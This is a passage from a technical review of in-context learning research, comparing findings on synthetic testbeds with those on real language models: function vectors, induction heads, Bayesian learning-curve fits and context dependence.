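The second prompt has no examples, so if the model answers "Yellow", information about the task must have come from the vector. The stand-in question keeps information about corn out of the vector. Across 18 simple tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this procedure kept about 80–90% of ordinary few-shot accuracy. Without examples or a vector, the models reached only 10–20%.

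The vector can also override the examples. Hendel and colleagues gave the model examples of picking the last item in a list but inserted the vector for picking the first. The model gave the first item 78% of the time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced this information to particular attention heads. They recorded each head's average output on prompts with correct examples. Then they shuffled the labels in a prompt, replaced one head's output with its recorded average, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They selected the ten most influential of the 448 heads in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The sum of those heads' average outputs is the task's function vector, which they added to the model's activations about a third of the way through the network. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks.

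| Model | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels plus vector | No examples | No examples plus vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These tests include only questions that the model answers correctly with ten proper examples, so the scores measure how much of that success the vector preserves. The vector preserves more when the prompt contains shuffled examples than when it contains none, probably because even shuffled examples show the format and kind of answer required. The vector therefore carries much, but not all, of what the examples provide.

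The effect doesn't depend on the original prompt format. After the words "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J almost never produced the opposite of x. With the vector for antonyms, it did so 68% of the time.

Most of these tasks, such as giving antonyms or capital cities, use knowledge from pretraining. Todd and colleagues describe the vector as triggering a procedure, not performing it. The experiments are therefore strong evidence about task recognition but weaker evidence about how a model learns a new mapping. Researchers also haven't settled what the vector contains. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that it is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. That would make it more like a weighted average of the examples than a separate statement of the rule.

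### Induction heads and function-vector heads

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the heads that produce function vectors with induction heads, the older explanation for in-context learning. The study covered 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To score heads for induction, Yin and Steinhardt repeated a sequence of 50 random tokens and measured how strongly each head attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time. To score them for function vectors, they used Todd and colleagues' label-shuffling test.

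The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score did not overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. But the two scores are correlated, and function-vector heads typically had induction scores around the 90th to 95th percentile, so disabling induction heads can also remove part of the function-vector mechanism.

The researchers disabled heads by replacing their outputs with an average over many prompts, a method called mean ablation. They ablated 1% to 20% of the heads and measured accuracy on 19 language tasks with ten examples each, using randomly chosen heads as a control. To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, they also ablated each type while sparing the top 2% of the other.

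Without this precaution, removing either induction heads or function-vector heads hurt accuracy, and removing function-vector heads hurt it more. With the precaution, removing induction heads from models with over 1 billion parameters hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop. The difference between the two effects grew with model size.

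Part of this result follows from how Yin and Steinhardt chose the heads. They selected function-vector heads for their effect on few-shot answers, but induction heads for their attention to repeated random tokens, so it is unsurprising that the former matter more for few-shot accuracy. They reduced the function-vector heads' advantage by using different tasks to select the heads and to test the ablations. It is also hard to explain through head selection why removing induction heads is no worse than removing random ones.

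The results also explain why earlier work favoured induction heads. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by the drop in prediction error between the 50th and 500th tokens. Yin and Steinhardt found that, on this measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters. Olsson and colleagues noticed another weakness in this measure. Removing most other heads appeared to improve in-context learning, because it damaged ordinary prediction and left more tokens for which context could make a difference.

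The effect of size may matter most for testbeds. In Pythia 70M, the smallest model, the two types of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy. Many testbed models are even smaller, so a testbed model that relies on induction heads could resemble a small language model but not a large one.

The mechanisms a model has also depend on how long it has trained. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction helps a model develop the later mechanism. This is still a conjecture, because they did not test whether function-vector heads would form if induction heads were removed during training. A testbed model that stops training early might have induction heads but no function-vector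 heads.

RegBench allows a partial comparison, because Akyürek and colleagues found a head much like an induction head in their transformer. Both groups looked at attention patterns, but they used different tests, and the ablation results come only from language models. Adding such heads to language models lowered perplexity, but Yin and Steinhardt's results give reason to doubt that few-shot accuracy would improve equally.

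### Copying in the Pythia models

If copying in context were a general algorithm, it should work equally well for any tokens. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta et al., 2025) tested this on prompts that contain ten random tokens, a target token, ten unrelated tokens, and then the first ten again. The model has to produce the target, and it can't have memorised the sequences because they are random.

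Pythia 70M was right 5% of the time and Pythia 160M 52%, while all the models with at least 410 million parameters scored above 98%. But accuracy fell when the patterns contained rarer tokens. In Pythia 12B, the correlation between accuracy and a token's position in the vocabulary, a rough guide to its rarity, was −0.76. Further training narrowed the gap between common and rare tokens but did not close it. Inserting a different set of ten random tokens into each copy of the pattern cut Pythia 12B's accuracy from 99.9% to 70.7%.

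Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is neither pure memorisation nor a symbolic algorithm that works regardless of the tokens involved. The evidence against memorisation is strong for this task. Performance depends on how rare the tokens are, which rules out a perfect copying algorithm but not induction heads. An attention head matches tokens by their learned vectors, and rare tokens probably have less reliable vectors because training provides fewer chances to adjust them. The same mechanism could therefore work less well on rare tokens.

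The timing fits the account of two mechanisms. Copying appeared between steps 512 and 1,000, about the point in training where Yin and Steinhardt found induction heads. Word translation from examples improved gradually and much later.

Niu and colleagues also studied the matrix that converts Pythia 12B's final activation to token scores. They split it into 5,120 directions and measured how strongly each direction alone supported the right answer. The strongest support from any single direction peaked around step 1,000, while the number of directions with strong support peaked around step 20,000. This pattern was similar for all six tasks, even though accuracy developed very differently across them. The researchers suspect a link with generalisation because the gap between common and rare tokens also peaked early and settled around step 20,000. The similar timing is weak evidence of a causal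 link, and they did not remove the directions to test it.

They ran these tests on Pythia and Llama models, not on testbeds. GINC would be poorly suited to repeating the rarity test because its symbols differ much less in frequency than English words do. A synthetic corpus whose symbols follow Zipf's law would work better.

### Task vectors in testbeds

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* makes the most direct comparison by applying Hendel and colleagues' method to small transformers trained from scratch. The researchers first trained a 3-layer model on linear regression with six-number inputs. They placed a marker between each input and its output, like the arrow in "Corn →", and tried four methods of extracting a vector there. The resulting predictions were nearly random, so they found no usable task information at the marker.

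They did find task vectors when each output directly followed its input, but at the position of the output. Inserting one reduced the squared error to about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random predictions, though ordinary prompting did somewhat better. The result depended on using 50 prompts per task, since vectors from a single prompt worked no better than chance. No single layer reliably encoded the task in models with five or six layers, but Hendel and colleagues found a clear best layer in much deeper language models.

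The researchers made essentially the same measurement on a language model and a regression model and got different results. They suggest that the language model has learned from text what an arrow means, while the regression model always receives inputs and outputs in fixed positions and doesn't need a marker. If that is right, the results differ because the regression model's training episodes have a rigid format. Training it on sequences with varied layouts would test this.

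The researchers added a second term to the training loss to encourage clearer task vectors. At each step, the model also had to answer a new question without examples, using only a vector taken from a chosen layer while it processed a prompt. In an 8-layer regression model, ordinary training produced vectors that were almost useless. With the added loss, inserting a vector worked nearly as well as giving the model examples, as long as the chosen layer was not one of the first.

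They used the same approach on GINC, but gave each combination of entity and property its own token, which removes the uncertainty about the current hidden state, and inserted 192 dashes at random positions in each document. For the added loss, they drew ten more tokens from the same HMM, put a dash among them, and replaced its activation with one from a dash in the document. The model trained this way did better than an ordinary one when given normal prompts, when vectors were inserted, and when 10% of the tokens in the prompt were random.

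On RegBench, the researchers placed a marker before the last symbol of each string. The added loss slightly improved ordinary in-context learning, and it improved the performance of inserted vectors much more.

These results show that models trained on GINC and RegBench can represent a task in one vector, and that doing so may make them more robust. They are weak evidence that the models would develop strong task vectors by themselves, because the added loss rewards such vectors. Hendel and colleagues' language models were trained without this loss, so the fair comparison is with the ordinary GINC and RegBench models, whose vectors performed worse. The paper also acknowledges a flaw in the GINC test. The vector comes from a dash that follows several tokens from the same HMM, so it may contain information about the sequence that a normal prompt without examples lacks.

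The paper extracts whole activations and doesn't score individual heads, so it can't show whether these models have function-vector heads.

### Kernel regression and the hidden Markov setting

The kernel-regression account of the HMM setting says how a transformer could approximate Bayesian prediction. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, an earlier version of the paper mentioned alongside the Bayesian derivation, propose that the model takes a weighted vote over the labels in the prompt:

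ŷ = Σᵢ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ) / Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

Here x is the question, xᵢ and yᵢ are an example's input and label, and K measures the similarity between two inputs. If three examples have similarities of 6, 3 and 1 to the question, and their labels are positive, negative and positive, then "positive" gets (6 + 1)/10 = 70% of the vote. Attention also computes weighted averages, so one layer could carry out the vote if earlier layers represented the inputs suitably. Bhattamishra and colleagues' nearest-neighbour heads in frozen GPT-2 are close to a special case where one example gets nearly all the weight.

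For a mixture of HMMs, two inputs count as similar if they affect the hidden state in similar ways. Han and colleagues prove that the weighted vote then comes close to the Bayesian prediction as the number of examples, n, grows. Part of the difference between the two predictions shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The rest is a fixed error that depends on how much the task's sequences differ from the pretraining data as a whole, so the predictions may never match exactly.

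They tested the idea on GPT-J. For each head, they calculated the vote using the head's attention to the examples as the weights, then compared the result with GPT-J's own answer. On six text-classification tasks, the vote from the best head for each task matched 63% to 86% of GPT-J's answers. The vote from a single head chosen for all six tasks matched 62% to 82%.

This shows that some heads contain much of the information in the model's answers, but not that the model uses them to answer. Choosing the best of 448 heads also makes the match look better than it would for a head chosen in advance. Ablating the best heads would be a stronger test. The paper also reports that votes based on a single head predicted the correct labels on MNLI 97.4% of the time, which needs checking because GPT-J itself scored only 38.3%.

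The theorem is about HMMs and the measurements are from a language model, so they don't compare the same thing in testbeds and real models. A plain weighted vote also can't be the whole mechanism in either, because it ignores the order of the examples, and both GPT-3 and the GINC transformers were sensitive to order. Random labels should also ruin a weighted vote's accuracy, which often doesn't happen in language models. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain order effects or robustness to random labels.

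The attention test would be easy to repeat on a transformer trained on GINC. The experimenter knows every transition table in GINC, so they could calculate the similarities in the theorem and compare them directly with the attention weights. Han and colleagues could not do this for GPT-J.

### A matched test of attention heads

*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) uses a design that could be extended to testbeds. It covers models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, each trained under four regimes. In each layer, it zeroes the outputs of the most induction-like 2% of heads and compares the effect on in-context learning with the effect of removing the same number of random heads. Applying this to a testbed would require tasks that its models can do. The result would be easier to interpret if function-vector heads were left intact, as in Yin and Steinhardt's work.

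TinyStories models suit such a test because their prompts can use ordinary words. Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick experimented on these models, but they measured predictions, not the contribution of individual heads. They saw an abrupt improvement on Olsson and colleagues' measure. This is poor evidence of a shared mechanism, because Yin and Steinhardt found that in models with fewer than 160 million parameters, removing either type of head affected that measure no more than removing random heads.

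The released TinyStories models have at most 33 million parameters, about half as many as Pythia 70M, which had very low function-vector scores. If a TinyStories model had no function-vector heads, its small size could be the reason. Separating the effect of size from the effect of training on stories would require a comparison with a model of the same size trained on ordinary text.

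## Do findings agree when synthetic and natural versions are run side by side?

Synthetic and natural versions of an experiment mostly show effects in the same direction, but there is little evidence that the effects match in size. Few studies run both versions, and those that do often measure different things in each. The two versions disagree in one study, where the effect grows with model size on synthetic tasks but not on natural ones.

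Agreement in direction is weak evidence by itself, because a testbed with no connection to language would still match the sign of an effect about half the time. Matching the size of an effect, or how it changes with the number of examples, is much less likely to happen by chance.

### A formula for the learning curve

Arora and colleagues make the most quantitative comparison. They derive a formula for how the probability of a correct answer rises with the number of examples, then fit it to models trained on GINC and to real language models.

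The formula describes an ideal Bayesian learner with a fixed list of tasks. It gives each task a prior probability and updates these probabilities after every example. If all the examples are equally informative, the learner gives the next correct example the probability

p(n) = Σₘ ρₘ·Pₘⁿ⁺¹ / Σₘ ρₘ·Pₘⁿ

where n is the number of examples so far, ρₘ is the prior of task m, and Pₘ is the probability that task m gives to a correct example. This is the same weighted average as in Xie and colleagues' theory, but with whole examples in place of tokens.

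With many tasks, this version has too many unknowns to fit reliably. Arora and colleagues therefore treat all the wrong tasks as equally good at predicting the examples and add an efficiency coefficient, K:

p(n) = [ρ₁·P₁^(Kn+1) + ρ₀·P₀^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₁·P₁^(Kn) + ρ₀·P₀^(Kn)]

The parameters have the following meanings:

- ρ₁ is the probability the model gives the right task before seeing any examples, and ρ₀ is the probability it gives the wrong ones.
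- P₁ is the probability of a correct answer once the model is sure of the task.
- P₀ is the probability of the same answer under the wrong tasks.
- K is the number of Bayesian updates that one example is worth.

The table shows the formula's predictions for invented values, with P₁ = 0.8 and P₀ = 0.2.

| Examples | ρ₁ = 0.1, K = 1 | ρ₁ = 0.1, K = 0.5 | ρ₁ = 0.01, K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
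| 1 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

A lower prior or lower efficiency delays the rise but doesn't change the level the curve eventually reaches. Only P₁ sets that level.

The formula can't produce a falling curve, whatever its parameters, because each example moves weight towards the tasks that best predict the examples. It therefore can't describe GPT-3's dip on LAMBADA or the similar dip in one variant of GINC. Arora and colleagues also left out the last tenth of each real model's context window because many of the models got worse there.

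### How well the formula fits

The three rival curves have no Bayesian derivation. The researchers fitted them to the model's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability:

- power law: C·n^(−α) + k
- bounded power law: C·(1 + n/n₀)^(−α) + k
- logistic curve: C/(1 + (n/n₀)^(−α)) + k

The natural version used seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The six datasets covered general knowledge, logical reasoning, three personality questionnaires, and harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. Each prompt contained as many examples as would fit.

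The table gives each curve's typical error as a percentage of the average probability. The figures for predictions from the first 10% and for real models without HarmBench are averages calculated from the paper's detailed results.

| Curve | GINC, fitted to all points | GINC, predicted from first 5% | GINC, predicted from first 10% | Real models, fitted to all points | Real models without HarmBench |
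|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 2.8% | 4.9% | 4.4% | 16.3% | 7.1% |
| Power law | 2.7% | 6.2% | 4.2% | 16.8% | 7.0% |
| Bounded power law | 2.7% | 11.4% | 5.7% | 16.4% | 6.8% |
| Logistic | 2.7% | 8.1% | 6.1% | 16.0% | 6.7% |

When fitted to all the points, the four curves do almost equally well on both kinds of model, and the logistic curve is slightly better than the rest on both. The Bayesian formula's small lead over the two power laws on real models depends on one case, Gemma 7B on HarmBench, where its error was 42%, compared with 58% and 63% for the power laws.

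The Bayesian formula was clearly better at predicting the rest of a GINC curve from the first 5% of its points. With 10%, the ordinary power law was slightly ahead on average. The Bayesian formula's advantage depended on the simplification described above. The version without it, which has a separate probability for every pair of tasks, had the highest error in the 5% test, at 18.2%. Arora and colleagues report this kind of prediction only for GINC, so the formula's main advantage on the testbed remains untested on real models.

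With GINC, the fitted priors can be checked against known values, which isn't possible with real models like Llama because nobody knows the true prior of a general-knowledge task in their training text. GINC's five concepts are equally common, so a correct fit should give each a prior of about 0.2. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly uniform, and K generally rose with the length of the examples, as it should if longer examples carry more information.

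The synthetic and natural versions therefore agree on the general shape of the curve, but this is poor evidence that they share a Bayesian mechanism, since curves that don't assume one fit just as well. Arora and colleagues likewise say that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but don't prove it.

### Does fine-tuning change only the prior?

Under the formula, if fine-tuning lowers only the prior of an unwanted behaviour, enough examples will bring the behaviour back, as in the last column of the table of invented values. If fine-tuning lowers P₁, the behaviour stays less likely even when the model has identified the task.

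On GINC, light fine-tuning on one concept mainly changed the priors, but heavier fine-tuning also changed how well the models predicted each concept's sequences. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one text over another, changed the predictions for all five concepts and even made those for the preferred concept less accurate.

For the natural comparison, they fitted the formula to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The tuned version had lower priors for unsafe behaviours, but the estimated probability of the unsafe task still approached 1 as examples accumulated. They conclude that instruction tuning changes only the model's priors over tasks, not its knowledge of them, which agrees with the GINC results for light fine-tuning.

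Their own fitted values don't support this conclusion. These are some of the estimates of P₁:

| Task | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| General knowledge | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Personality questionnaires | 0.53–0.63 | 0.98–1.00 |

K changed too, from 0.03 to 1.54 on the logic questions. The estimates may be unreliable, because different combinations of parameters can produce similar curves and the base model's performance declined in some long prompts. If they are accurate, instruction tuning changed much more than just the prior. The evidence better supports a narrower agreement between the two settings, that a behaviour with a low prior after fine-tuning can still become likely after many examples.

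### When training makes a model depend on its context

Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, study a different claim, that a model stores less in its weights if its training context already contains the information it needs. Such a model should do well when the context is helpful and badly when it is missing or misleading. They test this in natural-language pretraining, natural-language fine-tuning and synthetic pretraining.

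In the fine-tuning experiment, Qwen3 models were trained on multiple-choice questions about law, health, economics and psychology. Eight sentences of background came before each question. In one version, all eight supported the correct answer, and in another, all eight came from an unrelated subject.

They then tested the models on new questions with two kinds of context. Supporting contexts contain facts that point to the right answer, and conflicting contexts contain plausible statements that point to a wrong one. For example, one question asks which condition is most likely to cause symptoms like those of anxiety, and the answer is hyperthyroidism. A supporting sentence explains that hyperthyroidism produces too much thyroid hormone, while a conflicting one suggests that long-term malaise can be mistaken for anxiety.

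The gap between a model's accuracy with supporting and conflicting context measures how much it depends on the context. After training with relevant sentences, Qwen3-0.6B was 73.8% accurate with supporting context and 8.9% accurate with conflicting context, a gap of 64.9 points. After training with unrelated sentences, it was 47.7% and 25.6% accurate, a gap of 22.1 points. Without context, the model trained with relevant sentences was less accurate than the one trained with unrelated sentences (23.2% compared with 28.6%).

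### The synthetic version

The synthetic experiment used much smaller models, with 0.3, 1.5 and 7.5 million parameters, trained from scratch. Each prompt had several worked examples followed by a question, and only the answer to the final question counted towards the loss. There were four families of task:

- operations on 16-bit strings, such as changing every 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0
- rearrangements of eight-letter strings, such as reversing them
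- arithmetic on each digit of a five-digit number, keeping only the last digit of each result
- a Caesar cipher, which shifts every digit by the same amount

Here the examples in a supporting context follow the correct rule, and those in a conflicting context consistently follow a wrong one. If the task is to invert bits, for instance, the conflicting examples leave every bit unchanged. This is close to the flipped-label test, whereas the fine-tuning experiment uses misleading facts instead of examples.

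Training with more examples in each prompt widened the gap between supporting and conflicting contexts for bit and string operations, but made no difference for digit arithmetic and almost none for the Caesar cipher. The natural results were much more consistent, since training on relevant sentences widened the average gap at every model size.

Uzunoglu and colleagues suggest that a model comes to depend on its examples only when using them is simpler than learning the rule. They measured simplicity roughly, by the average size of the gradient, which determines how strongly each training step changes the weights. This average fell as they added examples on bit and string operations, but not reliably on the other two tasks. The result fits their explanation, but four tasks are a small sample. For natural text, they instead compared the gradients of different parts of the network, so they didn't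 test the same explanation on the synthetic tasks and natural text.

### Opposite trends with model size

The effect was stronger in larger models on the synthetic tasks where it appeared, but weaker in fine-tuning. The table shows the gap in accuracy between supporting and conflicting context, in percentage points, averaged over the four subjects.

| Qwen3 model | Before fine-tuning | After unrelated context | After relevant context | Relevant minus unrelated | Relevant minus original |
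|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 45.4 | 22.1 | 64.9 | 42.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.7B | 48.9 | 36.3 | 61.9 | 25.6 | 13.0 |
| 4B | 47.6 | 42.2 | 65.5 | 23.3 | 17.9 |
| 8B | 48.3 | 42.6 | 66.2 | 23.6 | 17.9 |
| 14B | 48.5 | 43.3 | 61.3 | 18.0 | 12.8 |

Uzunoglu and colleagues measure the effect by comparing models trained with relevant context to models trained with unrelated context. By this measure, the effect falls from 42.8 to 18.0 points as model size increases. Most of the fall comes from the models trained on unrelated sentences. The smallest of these learned to ignore its context, while the larger ones were affected much less. Compared with the original checkpoints, training with relevant context widened the gap by about 13 to 20 points, with no clear trend across model sizes.

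So the disagreement is smaller than it first appears, but it remains, because neither comparison shows an effect that grows with size. The difference in scale may explain this. The largest synthetic model had 7.5 million parameters, and the smallest Qwen3 model had 80 times as many. A tiny model may need extra capacity to use examples at all, while every Qwen3 model could already use its context before fine-tuning. Testing this would require synthetic models of several hundred million parameters, or natural-language models small enough to overlap with the synthetic ones.

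### Why the pretraining experiment is less direct

Uzunoglu and colleagues also pretrained models with 20 to 750 million parameters on long books. They kept the total at 10 billion tokens and varied the context window from 512 to about 32,000 tokens. Scores on language-understanding tests and multiple-choice questions peaked at a window of about 2,000 tokens and fell with longer ones, while prediction of ordinary text was best at about 8,000.

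They interpret the decline as a sign that models with longer windows store less in their weights. Another explanation is that these models are trained less on short inputs. The language-understanding questions average 135 tokens. With a 2,048-token window, about 6.6% of training predictions have 135 or fewer tokens of preceding text, compared with 0.4% with a 32,768-token window.

The paper's per-dataset results fit this explanation. The best window was 512 tokens for a dataset whose passages average 28 tokens, 2,048 for one averaging 88, and 8,192 for one averaging 504. The researchers accept that the best window depends partly on the length of the test inputs. This experiment can't separate the two explanations because it has no supporting or conflicting contexts, so the fine-tuning experiment is the better comparison with the synthetic tasks.

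The fine-tuning result also supports an earlier testbed finding. In Chan and colleagues' experiments with handwritten characters, models memorised fewer labels when they could usually copy the answer from the context. The studies differ greatly in their details, but both found that useful context can reduce what a model learns to do without that context.

### Breaking up parallel phrases in natural text

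In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested whether in-context learning depends on repeated patterns within natural documents. They define a parallel structure as two phrases in the same context window that follow the same distribution. For example, one passage contains "mortality rates again in 2015" and later "Infant mortality in 2013". The wording and the years differ, but learning to complete the first phrase should help a model complete the second.

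They turned this idea into a procedure for finding and breaking parallel structures:

1. They gave GPT-2 Small one training step on a batch of 128 phrases from a passage.
2. They measured how much this step raised the log-probability of the last token of a later phrase. A rise in probability from 0.02 to 0.03, for example, would score log(1.5) ≈ 0.41.
3. They marked the highest-scoring later phrases as parallel, trying several cut-offs from the top 5% to the top 20%.
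4. They replaced the last token of each marked phrase with a random one.

Chen and colleagues then continued training GPT-2 models of four sizes on the altered text. As a control, they trained other copies on text with the same number of randomly chosen tokens replaced. They tested the models on nine simple tasks, such as changing a verb's tense or copying the last word of a list, with 64 to 128 examples in the prompt. The table gives average accuracy above random guessing, in percentage points, for three of the sizes.

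| Model | Unaltered text | Random tokens replaced | Parallel structures broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 34.8 | 34.9 | 16.7 |
| GPT-2 Large | 38.6 | 42.6 | 24.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 38.7 | 41.2 | 24.0 |

On average across all four model sizes, breaking parallel structures reduced this score by 51.1%, while random replacement reduced it by 1.5%. The effect of random replacement varied widely by size. It improved the scores of the two largest models, so it must have reduced the smallest model's score by about a quarter.

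The damage was specific to learning from the prompt, and the models could still learn the tasks by changing their weights. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 128 examples of each task, those previously trained on text with broken structures were about as accurate as those trained on text with random replacements (62.4% and 62.1% for GPT-2 XL).

Exact repetition doesn't explain the whole effect. Breaking only the parallel structures that were not exact repetitions still reduced the score by 37.9%, compared with 17.5% for replacing tokens that depended on distant text in other ways. Breaking these structures even reduced the score on a copying task by 81.8%, although the text still contained phrases that repeat word for word. This fits Yin and Steinhardt's finding that induction heads contribute less to few-shot accuracy than function-vector heads do.

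### Is there a synthetic counterpart?

Chen and colleagues studied parallel structures only in natural text, but Hahn and Goyal tested a similar claim on their corpus of random programs. When they removed the loops, which create parallel structures throughout a document, in-context learning disappeared. The two results agree in direction, and the second suggests a plausible reason for the first: when operations repeat, a model can predict text better by inferring the operation from earlier text.

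The effect sizes can't be compared because the interventions are too different. Hahn and Goyal trained models from scratch on a corpus without loops. Chen and colleagues started from models that could already learn in context and trained them on text where familiar patterns kept ending in the wrong token. This teaches a model to stop relying on such patterns, which is more drastic than leaving them out of the training data. Their experiment is strong evidence that breaking parallel structures can destroy in-context learning, but weaker evidence that the ability needs them to develop. They acknowledge that training from scratch would be a better test but say it was too expensive.

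A child-scale corpus could make that test practical. Researchers could apply the same detection procedure to TinyStories and the program corpus, replace the same share of tokens in each, and train new models from scratch. The test requires models with some ability to learn from examples, and TinyStories models have shown barely any so far, so BabyLM or a larger filtered corpus might be a better choice.

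### More data, longer sequences and longer prompts

Gong and colleagues start from a mathematical bound and test its predictions on GINC and on real language. Suppose a model trains on N sequences of length T from each of k topics, and then receives a prompt of length Tₚ from a topic that may be new. Leaving out factors that depend on the model and its training, the bound on its average prediction error shrinks in proportion to

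1/√(k·Tₚ) + 1/√(k·N·T)

The first term reflects how well the model generalises to new topics, and the second reflects how well it has learned the topics it was trained on. Adding more sequences per topic reduces only the second term, so it can't make up for having too few topics.

In the GINC experiments, accuracy rose with the amount of training data and the length of the prompt. For the natural version, the researchers trained GPT-2 Large on 20 datasets for sentiment analysis, question answering and reasoning, treating each dataset as a topic. With 256-token sequences, increasing the number of sequences per dataset from 256 to 16,384 made training converge faster and improved the final result. With 16,384 sequences per dataset, longer sequences had the same two effects.

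Results from the two versions agree in direction, but nearly every account of learning predicts that more data helps. The natural version also takes its documents from task datasets rather than books or web pages, so it differs from ordinary pretraining. It provides some evidence that the trends in GINC extend to English words, but little evidence about whether in-context learning emerges from ordinary English text.

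The bound's second term depends only on the product N·T, so halving the number of sequences while doubling their length should leave it unchanged. Both sets of experiments include combinations that allow this sharper test. In the GINC experiments, 80 sequences of 1,280 tokens, 40 of 2,560 and 20 of 5,120 all give 102,400 tokens per topic. In the natural experiments, 16,384 sequences of 64 tokens and 4,096 of 256 both give about a million tokens.

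The formula gives only an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't guarantee equal accuracy in these cases. But if the products predicted accuracy equally well on both kinds of data, that would be much stronger evidence of agreement than two rising curves. If longer sequences improved accuracy more than the formula suggests on natural text but not on GINC, the difference would show what GINC leaves out. Length may well help more in natural documents, since they contain relationships that develop over many sentences.

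### Selection and disagreement

Published comparisons probably exaggerate how often testbeds agree with language models. Researchers often build a testbed to explain a result they already have, and they have little reason to publish one that fails to reproduce it. If three unrelated testbeds each have an even chance of showing the right trend, at least one will do so seven times out of eight. If a paper reports only a testbed that succeeded, the agreement will look like independent confirmation.

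The choice of task can have the same effect within a single study. Uzunoglu and colleagues' synthetic and natural results would have agreed if they had tested only bit and string operations, but would have appeared to contradict each other if they had tested only digit arithmetic and the Caesar cipher. Reporting all four makes the study more informative than reporting only the tasks that matched.

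Their opposite trends with model size are one of the few published disagreements described here. Another is the location of task vectors, which researchers found at the marker before the answer in language models but at the answer itself in a small regression model. In both cases the testbed reproduced the general phenomenon but not an important detail. This suggests that testbeds are more reliable for showing whether an effect can occur than for predicting where it occurs or how it changes with scale.

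Results can also disagree because the testbed models were poorly trained. Arora and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the predictions for each concept much faster in small, undertrained GINC models than in larger ones. Most of that difference disappeared when models of every size were trained with the same amount of compute. A researcher who compared only the undertrained models with real language models could have mistaken the effect of undertraining for an effect of size.

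Researchers could reduce selection bias by choosing the synthetic tasks, model sizes and measure of agreement before seeing the natural results. If the two versions use the same units, such as accuracy gained per example, the measure should include effect size. If they don't, as with misleading facts and misleading examples, it would be better to change one experiment before comparing the two. For instance, Uzunoglu and colleagues could give the Qwen3 models worked examples that follow a wrong rule, to match the conflicting contexts in their synthetic tasks.
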